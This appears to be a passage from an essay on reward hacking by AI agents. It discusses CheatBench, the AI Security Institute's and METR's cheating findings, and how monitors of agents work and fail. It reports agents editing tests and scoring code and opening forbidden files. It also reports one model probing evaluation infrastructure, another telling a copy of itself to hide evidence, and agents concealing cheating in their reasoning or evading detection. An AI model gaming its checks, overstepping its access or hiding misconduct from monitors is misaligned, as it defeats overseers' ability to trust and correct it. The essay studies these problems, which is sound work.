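People still have to use proxies, since the true objective is usually out of reach or too expensive to measure. Neth compares the costs using two measures. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap in value between the best affordable state and the state reached by maximizing the proxy. If finding and measuring the true objective would cost more than this, the proxy is the better choice. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap in value between today's state and the state reached by maximizing the proxy, and it is negative when maximizing the proxy improves on today's state.

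In the effort example, the ideal proxy loss is 1.31. The raters should check every fact if the loss from checking is smaller than that. If it is larger, maximizing the proxy makes sense only where the actual proxy loss is negative, as it is for the policy that starts with 2 units on each task. Otherwise, the developers would do better to leave the policy unchanged.

All of this assumes that the optimizer maximizes the proxy fully, but a developer can stop it earlier. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", the developer maximizes the best proxy available, stops as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge than the other remedies, because the developer only has to tell whether things are improving overall, not measure every feature or know what it is worth. In the ideal case, a policy that started with 1 unit on clarity and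 9 on checking would stop at 5 and 5 and lose nothing.

It can be hard to tell whether the target is wrong. The effects of optimizing for it may appear late, and unrelated factors may improve or worsen outcomes in the meantime. With language models, the people who would have to notice a decline are often similar to those who supplied the labels, so they may miss the same problems.

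## What if the system can act on its own evaluator?

A developer who plans to stop optimizing when things get worse needs measurements that the system hasn't altered. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead whoever reads it, but it can't change how the reader records the verdict. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, for instance to run code, edit files or search the web. The program that scores an agent may run on the same computer as the agent.

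NIST, the US standards institute, notes that running code gives an agent many new ways to complete an evaluation task without doing what the evaluator intended. It cites researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who saw models modify the tests or scoring code to get higher scores, often successfully.

### What the score describes

Let h be everything an agent does during a task, and o(h) the record of it that reaches the scorer, such as a finished file or a list of test results. The agent's reward is then P(o(h)), where P is the proxy. For a chatbot the record is the answer itself, so the earlier formulas could omit o.

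Suppose the proxy's error is at most ε on every possible record. By the earlier argument, the record the optimizer chooses is still nearly as good as the best one, but people care about the work behind the record. If the judgement of a record can differ by up to δ from a fully informed observer's judgement of the work, the loss can be as much as 2ε + 2δ.

For example, one agent honestly writes a program worth 6 points. Another writes a program worth 2 points and edits the tests so that they all pass. A program that really passed those tests would be worth 9. A reward model with an error of at most half a point gives the honest record at most 6.5 and the edited one at least 8.5. A perfect reward model gives them 6 and 9, so the edited record still scores higher.

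Developers can reduce δ without changing the reward model by keeping the tests where the agent can't write to them. If the agent can write its own score directly, neither ε nor the reward model matters.

### Three ways to get a false score

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints, and they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Sorting cases by where the false score comes from is more useful for understanding what robustness can do.

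In some cases the agent *fools the scoring function*, meaning the record is accurate but the proxy misjudges it. One team in the collection searched automatically for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers, and used a learned classifier to score how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts that worked, but also prompts that led the classifier to call safe answers unsafe, which filled its results with useless attacks. The team switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, which was more robust. The 2021 agenda described this problem, and a more robust proxy is the obvious remedy.

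In other cases the agent exploits a badly written test. Researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the video game NetHack, and it was scored as succeeding 40 percent of the time, which no earlier method had managed. But the test only checked for an Oracle symbol next to the player. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a creature that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters take on random appearances, and eventually one looked like the Oracle.

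That check was ordinary code that worked as written, so there was nothing in it to harden. The agent was also training on a learned reward, based on what a language model considered progress in the game. The researchers suspected that this reward made the agent a better explorer, which would explain why it found a loophole that earlier algorithms had missed. A good learned proxy can therefore expose a flaw in a fixed test used alongside it. A learned judge that read the whole episode might have noticed that the player never left the first level, but this would have helped only if the developers had let it overrule the test.

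A leaked answer key is also a flaw in the test. If an agent copies the right answer from the key, an accurate scorer that checks only the answer should give it full marks. Making that scorer more robust can't help, because the fault is in how the agent got the answer.

Finally, the agent can *change the scoring channel*, meaning anything that carries information from the work to the score. It might edit the tests, alter the scoring code or control what a judge reads. Dharna and colleagues describe a mild case in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills its code didn't use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the labeller only the code. A labeller that was harder to mislead would also have helped, so this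 case partly resembles fooling the scoring function.

| | Would a more robust learned proxy help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the scoring function | Yes | Better training or a different judge |
| Exploiting a badly written test | Only if it replaces or overrules the test | Rewrite the test |
| Copying a leaked answer | No, if it sees only the answer | Remove the answer, or check how the agent worked |
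| Changing the scoring channel | Only where the agent's influence is through what a learned judge reads | Keep the agent away from tests, scores and records |

Hardening only the proxy could push an agent towards tampering. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that an optimizer takes the easiest route to a high score. Suppose a task takes six hours to do properly, two hours to fake by fooling the reward model and four hours to fake by altering the tests. If developers harden the reward model until fooling it takes ten hours, altering the tests becomes the easiest route. By their argument, hardening leads the agent to do the task properly only if every dishonest route is harder than the task.

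Robust proxies may also reduce tampering indirectly. *CheatBench* cites controlled training studies in which rewarding models for simple forms of gaming led them to also tamper with their rewards. If that holds for ordinary training, proxies that reward less gaming, even of simple kinds, would produce fewer agents inclined to tamper.

### How often agents cheat when they can

CheatBench, which Hendrycks co-wrote, measures how often agents cheat when given the opportunity. Each task has three parts: a context that makes clear the agent should do its own work, a planted clue to a shortcut, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one task, the agent designs a protein so that a manager can assess its abilities, and an old log file mentions a colleague's accepted designs. Noticing the log is fine, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating.

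Most tasks don't explicitly forbid the shortcut. Phan and his co-authors reason that people rarely list every dishonest way to do a job, and that a ban would test obedience and hint that somebody is checking.

They tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematics, writing and board games. Average cheating rates across the categories ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The rates also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but cheated in 62 percent of the mathematics tasks, where the planted clue led to a supposed proof of the conjecture the agent was working on.

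Adding a single sentence to the instructions made a large difference for some agents:

| Agent | With "Don't cheat!" added | With a reminder to submit its own work | Original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.8% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.1% | 16.3% | 46.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.9% | 79.6% | 74.9% |

The software that connects a model to its tools also mattered. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its developer's own software and 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative. In a separate chess test, the researchers changed one sentence so that the test was about playing "other players" instead of beating the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 percent to zero, with twenty games in each condition. These rates therefore describe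 an agent in a particular setting and should not be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

The rates may also be higher than in ordinary work, because honest work can't succeed in several of the tasks. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the writing grader never rates original work as equal to the reference. The researchers wanted success to look possible, but agents in these tasks are repeatedly rejected without explanation. This is a reasonable way to study behaviour under pressure, but the tasks don't represent normal jobs. The measure also counts opening the forbidden file as cheating, even if the agent doesn't use the file and admits opening it.

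A low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted. Most of the cheating acts involve looking at reference material, so we learn more from the benchmark about copying than about altering the scoring channel.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own evaluations of hacking ability, where models must find a hidden string within set limits. It did not plant clues or prompt any model to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested tried to cheat in some attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates for the five models, from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates are much lower than most CheatBench rates, though the tasks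 and definitions of cheating differ.

AISI once accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure system.

The studies disagree somewhat about whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend among its five models and thinks training methods matter more than ability. CheatBench found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on a matched set of tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues. But GPT-5 cheated on every factorization problem and only 5 percent of protein tasks, so the difference depends heavily on the task. Both findings could be right if models need a certain level of skill to discover shortcuts, and training determines whether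 models above that level use them.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR measures ability with a *50 percent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

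| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats. Its success rate is 20 percent if the cheats count as failures, 70 percent if they count as successes and 40 percent if we ignore them. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the five tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Ignoring them could bias the rate, because models may well cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. In METR's case, it also left no data for several informative long tasks.

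METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Even a perfect cheating detector wouldn't have solved this problem, because finding a cheat doesn't show what the model would have done without the shortcut. To learn that, an evaluator has to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

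### Testing and monitoring the evaluator

The 2021 agenda recommended both robust proxies and regular tests for loopholes. Each of the three kinds of gaming needs a different test.

To test whether a policy is fooling the scoring function, developers can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the score changes. Suppose an answer scores 8. Removing its headings and bullet points without changing the content lowers the score to 5, but replacing the key fact with a false one and keeping the layout lowers it only to 7.5. The layout adds 3 points to the score, and the correct fact adds half a point. If most of a policy's improvement during training comes from features like layout, it is probably gaming the evaluator, and developers can discover this before anyone measures a fall in quality.

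This kind of stress test works in simulations too. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to play hide-and-seek that learned to "surf" on boxes because of a quirk in the simulated physics. That strategy should fail if developers rerun it with slightly different physics, whereas a good hiding place should still work.

Somebody has to check that each change preserves the answer's quality, since removing a summary's headings may make it harder to read. The test also finds only weaknesses related to the features its designers thought to vary.

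Developers can detect changes to the scoring channel by copying the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and scoring it with tests the agent never had access to. If the score falls, part of the original score came from the original environment. This doesn't catch an agent that found the right answer in a file, because the copied answer is still correct in the new environment.

Catching that requires looking at how the agent worked. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. They compared hidden tests, a language model judge and an automatic check for edited test files, and verified these methods against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

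AISI also has a language model read the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how much it misses. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds, and its staff also review transcripts by hand for all published capability results.

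Simpler methods did worse. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't reliably admit it, and they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorized in 40 percent of its cases.

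A monitor of this kind is itself a learned evaluator, so the robustness problem returns once developers train against it. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches 90 of these but wrongly flags 45 honest attempts. Two thirds of its 135 flags are correct, which is useful to a human reviewer. If developers instead throw out the flagged attempts and train on the rest, only 10 of the remaining 865 involve cheating, or about 1.2 percent. But the monitor missed all 10, and training will reinforce whatever they have in common.

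Developers can avoid this by using the monitor only to observe. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. But a developer who finds cheating will want to train the system to stop, and doing so optimizes the system against the monitor. For agents, the agenda's original proposal may be most useful here. Developers may not need a robust score for every possible piece of work, but they need a monitor that stays accurate while a system learns to avoid its alarms.

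### Does "adversary" fit better here?

Hendrycks called any policy that optimizes a proxy "functionally adversarial", but Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 policies were too weak to carry out the deliberate manipulation that adversarial Goodhart involves.

An agent can exploit something outside its task without being an adversary in this stronger sense. Dharna and colleagues include a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design a circuit that produced a steady electrical rhythm. The winning circuit instead picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The search had no representation of the laboratory, the researchers or the scoring rule, yet it still found a way to use them.

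Recent agents do have information of this kind, and sometimes write about it. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that submitting a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened the file in its next step. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and take it anyway. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

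Some evidence also supports a more innocent interpretation. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent, and notes that models often described their actions as allowed, perhaps through genuine misunderstanding. The large effect of small changes in wording fits this interpretation, since an agent determined to win by any means shouldn't stop because someone added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions. But the reminder could also suggest to an agent that someone is checking, and it might stop because it expects to be caught.

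CheatBench's data don't show whether suspicion restrains agents from cheating. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6 percent of cases, compared with 62.3 percent for the others. But an agent that finds a planted clue is more likely to suspect a trap and also has a better chance to cheat, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of suspicion. A better experiment would keep the rules and the opportunity the same and vary only whether the agent has reason to believe that somebody will read its record.

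Security engineers usually define an adversary by what it knows and what it can access, rather than by its motives. By that definition, "adversary" describes agents much better than it described the 2022 policies, because an agent may know that a scorer exists, look for information about it and sometimes alter it.

This also changes how much we can learn from a good test result. Gao and colleagues could rerun an experiment and expect the same curve, because the policy didn't behave differently when someone was measuring it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become *more* worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so requires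 deep access to the developer's internal systems.
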